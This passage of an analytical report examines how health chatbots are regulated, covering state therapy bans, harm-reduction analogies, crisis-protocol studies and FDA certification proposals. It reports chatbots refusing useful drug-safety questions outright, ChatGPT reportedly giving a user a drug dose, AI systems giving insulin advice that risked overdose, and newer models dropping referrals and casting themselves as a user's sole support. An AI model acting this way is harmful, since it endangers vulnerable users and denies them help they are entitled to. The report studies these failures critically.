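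The more troubling criticism is that the bans remove the more careful products. A company attracts the regulator's attention by calling its app therapy, but can avoid it by not mentioning mental health. When Ash's users move to ChatGPT, they lose the clinicians who reviewed flagged conversations and use a chatbot that was not built for therapy. How much this harms them is unclear. In the ChatMind trial, the therapy app relieved depression no better than ChatGPT did, though the trial was too small to measure rare harms. Users therefore probably lose more in supervision than in symptom relief. The bans also remove careless therapy apps.

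I think bans on posing as a therapist are easier to defend than bans on offering AI therapy. Bans on posing target a false claim that helps nobody, and they can apply to the products most people use. A ban on offering therapy would be easier to justify if it also covered ChatGPT, but then far more people would lose whatever help they get from it. This broader ban would also restrict ordinary conversation about feelings, so it might face a stronger First Amendment challenge, a risk Rinehart raises even for the Illinois law.

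The bans also differ in how well they allow for evidence that they are wrong. Vermont exempts research that an ethics or privacy board has approved, so a trial like Therabot's could run there, and the state lets professionals prescribe software devices. In Illinois, a licensed professional would apparently still have to conduct the therapy even if the FDA had cleared a chatbot for depression. Companies can run trials in the 43 states without such laws, so Illinois has not blocked evidence the way the FDA did with home HIV tests. But if a trial showed that an unsupervised chatbot worked, the legislature would probably have to change the law before anyone could offer it in Illinois.

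## Harm reduction: making unapproved use safer

The state bans leave ChatGPT available, so many people will keep asking chatbots about medical and psychological problems. Harm reduction means trying to make a risky practice less dangerous, on the assumption that it will continue. Moëll and Sand Aronsson apply this idea to medical chatbots and argue that small steps, such as checking an answer before acting on it, are worth taking even when the ideal isn't achievable.

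### Needle exchange

The best-tested example of harm reduction is needle exchange. When people who inject drugs share a syringe, traces of blood left in it can pass on HIV or hepatitis C. Since the 1980s, exchanges have handed out sterile equipment at clinics, pharmacies and vans. Using a clean needle prevents that transmission even if the person injects as often as before. Many exchanges also offer health advice and refer people to drug treatment.

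Fernandes, Cary and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs*, examined 13 reviews that drew on 133 studies. In the most recent pooled analysis, which covered ten studies, people who used the programmes had about a 34% lower risk of HIV. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 57% reduction to a 1% increase, so it just includes no effect. The higher-quality studies showed a 58% reduction.

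Results for hepatitis C were mixed. An analysis of seven North American studies found a 62% higher risk among people who used needle exchanges. A British analysis found that people with a clean needle for every injection had about half the odds of infection compared with people without a full supply, and that adding opioid substitution treatment, such as methadone, lowered the odds by nearly 80%. Hepatitis C also spreads through shared filters and cookers, which a new needle doesn't replace.

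In the 1990s, studies in Montreal and Vancouver found more new HIV infections among people who used needle exchanges than among people who did not. The difference may reflect who used the exchanges. Later reviewers pointed out that they had attracted people at high risk, including cocaine users, who inject more often than heroin users. The early programmes also limited how many needles each person could have. After both cities expanded their programmes, follow-up studies no longer found a higher risk.

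Opponents of needle exchanges argue that free needles encourage drug use. In one review, five studies measured how often people injected; one found a decrease and four found no difference. Everyone in these studies already injected drugs, so the results can't show whether exchanges lead other people to start. Most of the studies were also observational and of low quality.

### How diabetes professionals came to support home-built systems

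Clinicians faced a similar choice when patients began building insulin systems that no regulator had approved. Diabetes UK's *Do it yourself (DIY) closed loop* notes that clinicians feared legal or regulatory action if they gave advice based on data from these systems. The charity told them to keep caring for users but not to recommend the systems or bring them up. Roberts and colleagues found that even clinicians who knew about the systems generally waited for patients to mention them.

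Roberts and colleagues argue that this silence damages trust, because a patient who discovers that her doctor left out an option may doubt the rest of the advice. They also conclude that guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, allows doctors to raise the subject and may sometimes require it.

In November 2021, an international group of 44 health professionals and four legal experts published practical guidance for clinicians. In *Open-source automated insulin delivery*, Braune, Lal and colleagues (2021) ask clinicians to discuss the systems with patients, support those who choose them, document the conversation and report any harm. Nine diabetes organisations endorsed the guidance, according to the Berlin Institute of Health, but Australia's main diabetes bodies did not, according to AusDoc's *International panel offers consensus guidance for loopers*.

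Acceptance grew as the evidence improved. No randomised trial had been completed when Braune and colleagues wrote. The New Zealand trial followed in 2022, and the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in 2023. Lal, Braune and colleagues describe both as landmarks in *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026), though several of these researchers also worked on the guidance and one co-founded OpenAPS. According to Diabetes Voice, the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards of care explicitly acknowledge the value of open-source systems.

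### Asking patients about chatbots

The same four steps can be adapted to a patient who uses a chatbot:

| Step | Home-built insulin system | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss | Present approved devices too, and explain that the home-built system is unregulated | Ask which chatbot the patient uses and for what, and explain that nobody has approved it for that purpose |
| Support | Keep providing regulated devices, and help review glucose data | Keep providing treatment, and offer to go through an answer that worries the patient |
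| Document | Record what the patient was told about the risks | Record the chatbot, the model if known, and what the patient uses it for |
| Report | Tell the health authority or regulator about any harm | Tell the maker, and the regulator if the product is a medical device |

No study appears to have tested whether asking patients about their AI use makes them safer, though asking might have helped doctors explain the sodium bromide poisoning sooner.

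Clinicians find it harder to support patients who use chatbots than those who use insulin systems. A diabetes nurse can review a week of glucose readings in minutes, but a clinician has no equally quick way to check a year of chatbot conversations about depression. The clinician can at least ask whether the chatbot has advised the patient to change a medicine or put off an appointment, and whether the patient has told anyone else about the problem.

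### Written guides and warnings

A group of patient advocates, clinicians, technologists and ethicists is writing *The Health Chatbot Users' Guide*, which it described in *Nature* in 2026. Digital Health Insights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) reports that by March the group had identified three things users should not do: enter identifying information, use a chatbot in a medical emergency, or use one to calculate a dose. The group planned to survey experts and publish the guide later in the year.

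The rule on doses has the best support, because all six AI systems in the study of children's insulin sometimes gave advice that risked an overdose. The rule on emergencies is correct but may not help people who don't realise they are having one. It would be more useful if it listed symptoms, such as crushing chest pain or sudden weakness on one side, and told people to call an ambulance for these before opening a chatbot.

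Among other uses, the group suggests preparing questions for appointments, which is low-risk, and checking facts, which is more doubtful. Digital Health Insights itself notes that models tend to accept false health claims that resemble real clinical notes.

No trial of such a guide appears to have been published. Users of home-built insulin systems rely heavily on written instructions, but Braune and colleagues acknowledge that these users need more motivation, health knowledge and digital skill than most people have.

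The Petrie-Flom Center article on drug advice reports that the share of AI responses with a medical disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Nobody seems to have tested whether chatbot disclaimers prevent injuries, though ephedra injured people despite the disclaimer on supplement labels. A user with chest pain can't act on a general statement that a chatbot is not a doctor. A warning about a specific symptom that includes where to get care is more likely to help, and the model can put it in its answer.

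### Safer answers from the model

Suppose a woman with pain when she urinates asks whether she can take antibiotics left over from last year. A chatbot could refuse to answer or tell her how many to take. A harm-reduction answer would be somewhere in between:

1. It asks about red flags, meaning signs that the problem may be more serious. Here they include fever, back pain, vomiting and pregnancy.
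2. It gives safety information: the old drug may not work against this infection, and she should not take it if she has reacted badly to it before.
3. It tells her to get care the same day if she has any red flag, and otherwise suggests a pharmacist or doctor who can choose the right drug and dose.

The best evidence for this approach comes from CARE-Bench, in which a short safety instruction made models ask for missing information more often and reduced under-triage by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The test used prepared cases, so the gain for real patients could be smaller. Even with the instruction, the models usually failed to ask, which suggests that an instruction alone is not enough. Too much caution would also be harmful, because a model that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would fill emergency departments, and its users might learn to ignore it.

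### Questions about illegal drugs

Safety information can help people who ask an AI about illegal drugs, the subject on which refusal is most tempting. Suppose a man says he is about to take an opioid at a party where he has been drinking. Without suggesting a dose, a safety answer would tell him that alcohol and opioids together can stop his breathing, and urge him not to combine them and not to use drugs alone. It would also describe the signs of an overdose and explain that naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose while someone calls an ambulance. A refusal would give him none of this information.

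In a Petrie-Flom Center article, Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon propose that chatbots follow the same rule as American doctors, who may not prescribe drugs such as heroin but may, under federal law, counsel patients who use them. The American Society of Addiction Medicine recommends counselling on safer use. Etkin and Joralemon would have chatbots explain how to test a drug for fentanyl but not how to make methamphetamine, and refer users to addiction specialists and harm reduction services.

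The line is harder to keep in a long conversation. ChatGPT reportedly gave Sam Nelson both a warning and a dose, the kind of lapse that the proposed pharmacist's duty would cover. Etkin and Joralemon also point out that chatbots lack the legal immunities that protect needle exchange workers and poison centres, so companies have a reason to refuse even when answering would be safer.

Needle exchange only partly supports letting chatbots give drug safety information, because an exchange mostly serves people who already inject, while a chatbot also answers curious teenagers and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 study in which chatbots gave good answers about substance use but occasionally dangerous ones. A warning that a combination can kill is unlikely to encourage a beginner, but telling them a dose might. That favours giving safety information over a blanket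 refusal, as long as the chatbot withholds doses from everyone. Nobody has compared overdoses under the two policies.

### Crisis protocols and the new state laws

Companies can also adopt crisis protocols, which specify what a chatbot does when a user mentions suicide. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer such users to crisis services. By mid-2026, 11 more states had passed 12 chatbot laws, according to Manatt Health. Ten of those laws require systems that detect suicidal thoughts or other crises and respond appropriately, for example by giving the 988 crisis line number.

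These laws have had little time to work, and seven of the ten with crisis requirements take effect only in 2027. Most of the 12 laws also require a reminder that the chatbot is a machine. This may help people who have come to believe otherwise, but most users presumably know already.

Safety also depends on what a chatbot does after it detects a crisis. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, published in October. In each conversation, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

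All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, almost always in their first reply. After the first refusal they behaved very differently. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through 9.94 of the ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Some results for five of the chatbots:

| Chatbot | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Conversations that returned to outside help after the change of subject |
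|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 76.0% |

How long a chatbot keeps recommending outside help is, on its own, a poor measure of safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its recommendation but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe, while Claude Opus 5.5 always asked but stopped referring the user to anyone else. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the recommendation and asked about safety, but its successor, GPT-6 Luna, kept recommending help for only about half as long. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

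Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. A user who fears burdening other people may welcome that, but she could end up confiding only in the chatbot.

When the user refused outside help, only 2% of the chatbot replies that urged it asked what stood in the way. Suicide prevention courses teach laypeople to ask that question, and the answer can matter more than a phone number. Repeating the crisis line's number would not help the survey participant who was afraid to leave a husband with Alzheimer's, but discussing who could care for him might.

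Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that most people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide do not call. Training that encourages people to seek help has improved their attitudes toward it but has not, on average, made them more likely to do it. A law that requires only a referral therefore mandates what all 17 chatbots already do, and many people will not act on the referral.

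The study has limits. The simulated users refused in the same words every time, and the researchers reached the models through a developer interface, without the extra safeguards that a consumer app may add. The study measured only what the chatbots wrote, so it cannot show which approach would lead a real person to accept help. That would take a trial, which companies could run by randomly assigning users to different follow-up questions.

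### Long conversations and age checks

Changing the subject, as that study did, is also a simple way to test whether a chatbot still takes account of an earlier disclosure. After the user moved on to medieval history, ChatGPT's default model asked about safety in only 1.6% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A company could periodically run a separate check on the whole conversation, so that an early warning sign still counts 30 messages later. The layered system for detecting suicide risk kept working over 18 turns, but nobody has published a comparable test on conversations lasting months.

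Protections for minors have even less evidence behind them. From January 2027, New York will require companies to check users' ages before giving them access to AI companions, but a teenager who fails the check may move to a general-purpose chatbot. According to Manatt Health, nine other states' laws add safeguards for minors such as limits on content, on features designed to keep users engaged, or both, along with tools for parents. Limits on engagement address a plausible cause of harm. Parental monitoring is a harder choice because it may alert a parent in time but may also stop a teenager from mentioning suicidal thoughts.

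### Legitimacy and the burden on patients

Safer-use advice could make an unsafe product look respectable. The experience with needle exchange is somewhat reassuring, because people who already injected did not inject more often. The diabetes organisations also showed that it is possible to support users without approving the product. Diabetes Australia called home-built systems "highly experimental" and declined to endorse them, but insisted that their users must continue to receive care.

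Unlike needle exchange workers, who don't sell heroin, an AI company profits from continued use of its product and could cite a doctor's guide or its own crisis protocol as proof that the product is safe. Home-built insulin systems gained much of their acceptance after a trial and an FDA clearance, but a therapy chatbot could gain a similar reputation from advice leaflets alone.

Another worry is that harm reduction makes patients do safety work that the maker should do, which is a strong objection to guides and disclaimers. A user has to find the guide, understand it and remember it while ill or frightened, so it will probably help educated and confident people most. If a user is injured, the company that published the guide may also argue that they ignored it. Needle exchange supplied clean needles instead of relying on users to sterilise equipment, and the results were better when people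 had enough for every injection.

The closest equivalent for AI is a change to the model or the crisis protocol, which reaches every user without any effort from them. The objection hardly applies to these changes, so they should come first, and companies are the ones who can make them. Guides and doctors' questions are still useful in the meantime, because someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain tonight cannot wait for the next model. Guides and doctors can also avoid excusing the company by saying plainly that nobody has approved the product for medical use and that its maker remains responsible for what it does.

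## Certification: approving or accrediting AI for care

A certifier tests products against a standard and then marks, lists or authorises those that pass. Certification therefore covers FDA clearance as well as a badge in an app library. It would let a doctor who practises harm reduction recommend an approved chatbot to her patient, whereas now she has to tell the patient that the chatbot is unapproved.

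### What a certificate needs

A certificate protects people only under these conditions:

1. The object is fixed, so that the product people use is the one the certifier tested.
2. The test is valid, so that a pass predicts good results among the people who will really use the product.
3. Someone keeps checking after approval and can withdraw the certificate.
4. Users prefer certified products, or an insurer, doctor or law steers them that way.

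Past schemes have broken down at each of these points.

### 23andMe

The company 23andMe sold a $99 saliva test that reported on ancestry and more than 250 diseases and health conditions. In November 2013 the FDA ordered it to stop marketing the test because the company had not shown that the health results were accurate. The agency feared that a woman wrongly told she carried a cancer-causing BRCA mutation might have her breasts removed, or that a customer might change the dose of a medicine. 23andMe stopped giving new customers health reports but kept selling ancestry results and raw genetic data.

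The FDA then let the reports back in stages. In 2015 it authorised one test for carriers of a rare inherited disorder called Bloom syndrome. It authorised risk reports for ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease, in 2017, and a report on three BRCA mutations in 2018. The company had to show that its laboratory results were accurate and that ordinary people understood the reports.

This worked because each certificate covered something narrow and stable, such as a named gene variant. But more than a thousand BRCA mutations are harmful, so a customer without those three could still carry another harmful one. Some customers also took their raw data to uncertified websites for interpretation. In 2018 the testing company Ambry Genetics rechecked variants that 49 patients had found in such data, and 40% were false positives. Those patients had been referred for confirmation, so the rate among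 all customers could be different.

### The NHS Health Apps Library

In 2013 the NHS in England opened an online library of apps that its reviewers had approved as clinically safe and compliant with data protection law. In a study published in BMC Medicine in 2015, Kit Huckvale and colleagues tested 79 of them by entering invented personal details and intercepting what the apps sent. Of the 35 apps that sent identifying information over the internet, 23 did not encrypt it. Four sent identifying and health information together without encryption. No app encrypted the personal information it stored on the phone.

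Huckvale and colleagues questioned whether people can trust a scheme that relies heavily on developers' disclosures. Running the apps and monitoring their network traffic would have revealed the problem. Simon Leigh and Steve Flatt reported in 2015 that only 4 of the library's 14 apps for depression and anxiety offered any evidence of benefit from patients' outcomes, and only 2 of those 4 used validated measures. The NHS closed the library that October.

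### Germany's provisional listing

Since 2020, German doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe health apps, and the public insurers that cover about 73 million people must pay for them. A federal agency decides within three months whether to list an app. If the maker has not yet proved a benefit, the agency can list the app provisionally for a year, or up to two with an extension, while the maker runs a study. Insurers pay during that time, and the agency removes the app if the study doesn't show a benefit.

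By the end of 2024 the agency had listed 68 apps. The insurers' national association, which wants proof earlier, says only 12 had proved a benefit when they were first listed. The scheme does eventually require proof, because provisional listings expire. Patients also have a reason to choose a listed app, since their insurer pays for it. Most listed apps are structured programmes, such as courses of cognitive behavioural therapy, whose content changes little from one user to the next. A generative chatbot would be harder to list on the same terms because its responses vary.

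### Certifying the company

The FDA tried to address constantly changing software by assessing the companies that make it. In 2017 it chose nine companies for a precertification pilot, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Tidepool. Under the plan, a company with good engineering practices and a record of monitoring its products could have released lower-risk software after a shorter FDA review, or none.

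The agency ended the pilot in September 2022. Its existing powers had allowed it to try the approach on only a few products, and it concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation. It also never established that a company's score predicted the safety of its software, and a careful company can still release a bad product.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is the agency's fullest account of how it might certify generative AI. It is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public and does not change policy. The FDA left open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

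FDA reviewers normally test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but a chatbot accepts anything a user types. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

The FDA would first place each function of a product on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

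- information that directs nobody, such as a score for the risk of heart disease
- information that directs action, such as strong advice to go to an emergency department
- action under a health professional's supervision, such as prescribing
- action with no supervision

The other axis measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department ranks high, even though the AI is only providing information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

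Several of the FDA's ideas would strongly affect chatbots. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. Products for patients might be ranked as higher risk than products for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Reviewers would consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. They would also count sending too many people to hospital as a harm.

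### Two chatbots on the grid

Suppose one company wants to certify a chatbot that explains blood results before an appointment, and another wants to certify one that treats depression with no clinician involved.

| | Explains blood results | Treats depression without a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Starts as information that directs nobody, but moves up if it tells the user to stop a medicine | Somewhere between directing action and acting unsupervised, because the conversation is itself the treatment |
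| Consequences of a wrong output | Limited for slightly raised cholesterol, severe for a missed sign of leukaemia | Severe, because it can miss a suicidal crisis |
| Evidence that would fit | Tests on real patients' questions, plus a check on whether reassured patients still see their doctor | A randomised trial lasting months, with a count of missed crises |

The placements in this table are an interpretation of the FDA's criteria, and others could fairly disagree. The results chatbot has no single position because its risk depends on the user's illness and next question. The therapy chatbot is hard to place because the FDA's examples of action are things like diagnosing and prescribing, and talking resembles neither. The last row is also an inference, since the agency has not said how much evidence it would expect for each part of the grid.

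### Testing a chatbot like a trainee doctor

The FDA's proposed test is modelled on medical training, which doesn't examine students on every patient they might meet. One of its two stages, benchmarking, resembles a board exam. The agency lists ten elements and would choose those that suit the product. The ten include recognising emergencies, staying within scope, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when the user rephrases a question or the conversation runs long. Refusing too often would count as a failure.

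Clinical confirmation resembles supervised practice. The company could test the product on past patients' questions, run it alongside real care with its answers hidden, or have it talk to trained actors. It could also have clinicians judge the product's work on real cases, or conduct a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The agency would test the finished product, not the underlying model. This is sound because a safety instruction or a crisis protocol can change the results. But a chatbot could easily pass benchmark tests and still serve its users badly. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models did far better alone than when ordinary people used them. Of the five kinds of clinical confirmation, only a prospective study is designed to show what patients do with the chatbot's answers, and the FDA says it might not always require one.

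Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a pass mark should come from a specification of what the device must do, and that the FDA does not discuss how a company would write one for a product whose outputs vary. She thinks that question should come before the rest.

### Checking after release

A chatbot can change after it passes review, even if its maker does nothing. For example, a therapy app may run on another firm's model, and that firm may update it. The FDA suggests three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for signs of declining performance. A company could also agree on a plan with the agency in advance that would let it make certain changes without a new application.

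The paper's most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Lenz says the FDA has endorsed similar trade-offs for other devices but has been reluctant to make them, and that its monitoring ideas may require new powers.

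Ongoing checks seem much better at catching some harms than others. Repeated benchmarks would probably catch an update that made a chatbot worse at calculating doses. Random samples are poor at catching rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous reply, a clinician who reads 1,000 at random has about a one in ten chance of seeing one. Even a perfect review of conversations would not show that a user the chatbot had reassured later died, unless someone linked the chat to her medical records.

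The FDA also suggests a voluntary file on each foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products run on. The developer would give the agency confidential details such as the model's training data, known failures in health care and promises to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. MedTech Dive quotes a lawyer who compares this to the files that capsule makers submit without revealing their recipes to drug companies. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything.

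### What counts as a device, and the public comments

The discussion paper does not settle which software the FDA would regulate. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold question for many developers and says the grid does not map clearly onto the three existing medical device classes. Intended use still determines whether the FDA regulates a product, so the grid would apply to a company that seeks approval for a depression chatbot, but a company whose terms disclaim medical use could argue that the grid does not apply to it.

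It is also unclear how many generative AI devices the FDA has already authorised. An HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any, but it cleared UpDoc, which uses an LLM. HHS may not count UpDoc because its LLM does not calculate the doses.

More than 500 comments had come in after the October deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) presents the business case. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide whether software is a device before applying the grid, and to publish objective criteria with worked examples. It opposes treating products for patients as riskier by default, and would replace claims of general "competency" with tests of particular tasks. Its warning about sudden jumps in regulation across the grid is persuasive, since companies might design around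 a boundary instead of reducing risk. Its objection to treating patient products as riskier by default is weaker, because users often failed to identify a chatbot's correct suggestions.

Doctors and hospitals worry more about responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Patient advocates want the FDA to look beyond products sold as medical. Luis Gil Abinader of the nonprofit Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of companions and chatbots, however companies market them. In an earlier consultation, *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Singh, Vecchione and colleagues, 2025) made the related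 argument that people's everyday use of chatbots for emotional support is hard to fit within the concept of intended use.

According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's work, because states traditionally license the practice of medicine.

### Advice on therapy chatbots

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed AI therapy on 6 November 2025. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion, so the committee gave no advice on the chatbots that most people use. The FDA's summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), records the committee's views on several hypothetical products.

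| Imaginary product | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who are not in therapy | Could widen access. Trials need a stronger comparison than a waiting list, few exclusions and a count of missed safety events, starting under clinicians' oversight |
| The same chatbot without a prescription, for people already diagnosed | Only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use and a way to verify the diagnosis |
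| Non-prescription chatbot that diagnoses and treats depression by itself | Much riskier. Current AI cannot reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts |
| The same chatbot for several "sadness-related" conditions | The highest risk, needing a very high standard of evidence |
| Prescription chatbot for people aged 21 or under | Large paediatric trials and continuous clinician oversight. Strong discomfort with any use without a prescription |

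The Therabot trial would not meet the committee's standard for even the first product because of its waiting-list control and its exclusions. The Kai trial comes closer because it included group therapy.

Nicholas Jacobson, who helped to develop Therabot, warned the committee against rigid prescription-only rules for AI therapy, because so many people already use unregulated models. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research nonprofit, argued that products for major depression should not be available over the counter, and doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed a warning label. They disagree partly over what patients would use instead. Someone denied a prescription chatbot loses little if she would otherwise see a therapist, but if she would otherwise open ChatGPT, strict rules may leave her with an untested product.

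Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said that once the FDA authorises an autonomous chatbot, the company may use the authorisation as a defence against lawsuits from injured users. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, the FDA's most demanding approval, for high-risk devices, does block most injury claims under state law, but the more common 510(k) clearance generally does not. An approval process that weakened users' right to sue would therefore need to be very good at preventing harm.

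### Pilots, verifiers and licences

Other American schemes would certify AI without waiting for the FDA to settle its policy, or would let companies start before full review.

| Scheme | What it approves | Who checks, and how | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | An AI that renews prescriptions, under temporary relief from state rules | Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Later they review 5–10% a month | In its first phase in April 2026 |
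| FDA's TEMPO pilot | Digital health devices, including a phone service from the company Limbic in which an AI voice gives cognitive behavioural therapy | Companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual authorisation | First participant announced in July 2026 |
| Connecticut's verifiers | AI models in general | Up to five independent verification organisations | Passed in 2026 |
| Idaho and Iowa bills | AI providers, licensed in tiers by a new Board of Autonomous Medical Practice | Two years of provisional practice under state supervision, with safety tests and audits | Neither passed in 2026 |

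Manatt Health describes the state schemes, and MedTech Dive describes TEMPO's exemption. Utah's scheme is the most advanced test of AI acting like a prescriber. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the scheme's immediate suspension, complaining that nobody had consulted the board and that overseeing refills is a job for licensed practitioners. State officials refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

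The phases make sense, but the early ones are too small to reveal rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous error for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such error among the first 250 patients and a 29% chance of seeing none among all 1,250. An AI that renews prescriptions is still much easier to certify than one that provides therapy, because its task is defined, it has few possible decisions, and a doctor can judge each one from the record.

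Independent verifiers could fix the main fault of the NHS library if they tested products themselves, but they would be tempted to be lenient if the companies chose and paid them. The FDA is also considering outside testers for jobs such as maintaining test data and judging answers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

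Licensing AI as a provider suits its open-ended work better than clearing it for one narrow use. But a medical licence covers one person throughout a career, and a doctor who loses it can lose their livelihood. An AI company can replace its model overnight with one that has not passed the same tests. Licences would need to cover a specific version of the model, or be granted to a company on condition that it retests whenever it changes the model.

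### The UK, the European Union and Australia

Regulators elsewhere also rely mainly on the maker's stated purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot that disclaims medical use mostly stays outside their device rules. In February 2025 the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on which digital mental health tools count as devices, based on what they are for and how sophisticated their functions are. The agency also runs a test programme, the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work together on the problems of approving AI devices.

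The European Union's system, which uses outside assessors, is stricter on paper. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's medical device rules and exempting medical devices from most of the AI Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration treats a chatbot as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. It has excluded from device regulation some digital mental health tools that follow established clinical guidelines and cite them to the user. Australia also accredits digital mental health services against national standards. These cover the organisation's safety practices as well as its software, so they can still apply after an update. However, a company that does not call itself a mental health service has little reason to seek accreditation.

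### Competing with a free chatbot

Certification does not protect people who never use a certified product. Companies can avoid paying for the trials and monitoring that approval requires by making no medical claims. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because nobody wants to go first. Woebot closed while still seeking approval.

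Approval has not guaranteed income either. In 2017 the FDA authorised an app for substance use disorder from Pear Therapeutics, another company in the precertification pilot. It was the first prescription app authorised to treat a disease. Pear filed for bankruptcy in 2023 and blamed insurers that would not pay. At the November 2025 meeting, Bradley Karlin of the federal health research agency ARPA-H said that insurers do not yet cover stand-alone conversational tools.

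Certification also does little to address speed, the reason people give most often for asking a chatbot. A certified app that needs a prescription takes longer to access than ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that such an app works much better, and the small ChatMind trial found no advantage over ChatGPT. Makers of certified apps would have to sell them on safety, which most users cannot see for themselves.

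Certified products have done better when a health system pays for them or offers them to patients. German patients had activated about 861,000 app prescriptions by the end of 2024, according to the insurers' association. That is a good number for a new treatment, but far smaller than the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health.

In England, Limbic's chatbot, which patients use to refer themselves to NHS talking therapies, was certified as a medical device in 2023. A study of 129,400 patients in 28 services, published in Nature Medicine in 2024, found that referrals rose by 15% in services that adopted it and by 6% in similar services that did not. Company staff led the study. The chatbot collects information but does not give therapy, and patients found it on the website where they were already seeking care, so they did not have to choose it over ChatGPT.

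The American TEMPO pilot has a similar advantage. It is linked to a Medicare programme for chronic conditions that pays a maximum of $180 to $360 per patient a year, according to Manatt Health, so participants can be paid as well as exempted. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association also urged the committee to support a public list of cleared mental health tools, which would at least help therapists who want to recommend one.

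The alternative is to require certification for certain functions wherever they appear, including inside ChatGPT. A regulator could start with tasks it can define, such as responding to chest pain or to a user who mentions suicide, and leave ordinary conversation alone. This would reach far more people than any approved app. It would also need a workable boundary between health advice and other conversation, and a regulator willing to make a company switch off a function that fails. 23andMe sought authorisation because the FDA had stopped it from selling health reports until it was authorised, whereas OpenAI can keep answering health questions without applying.
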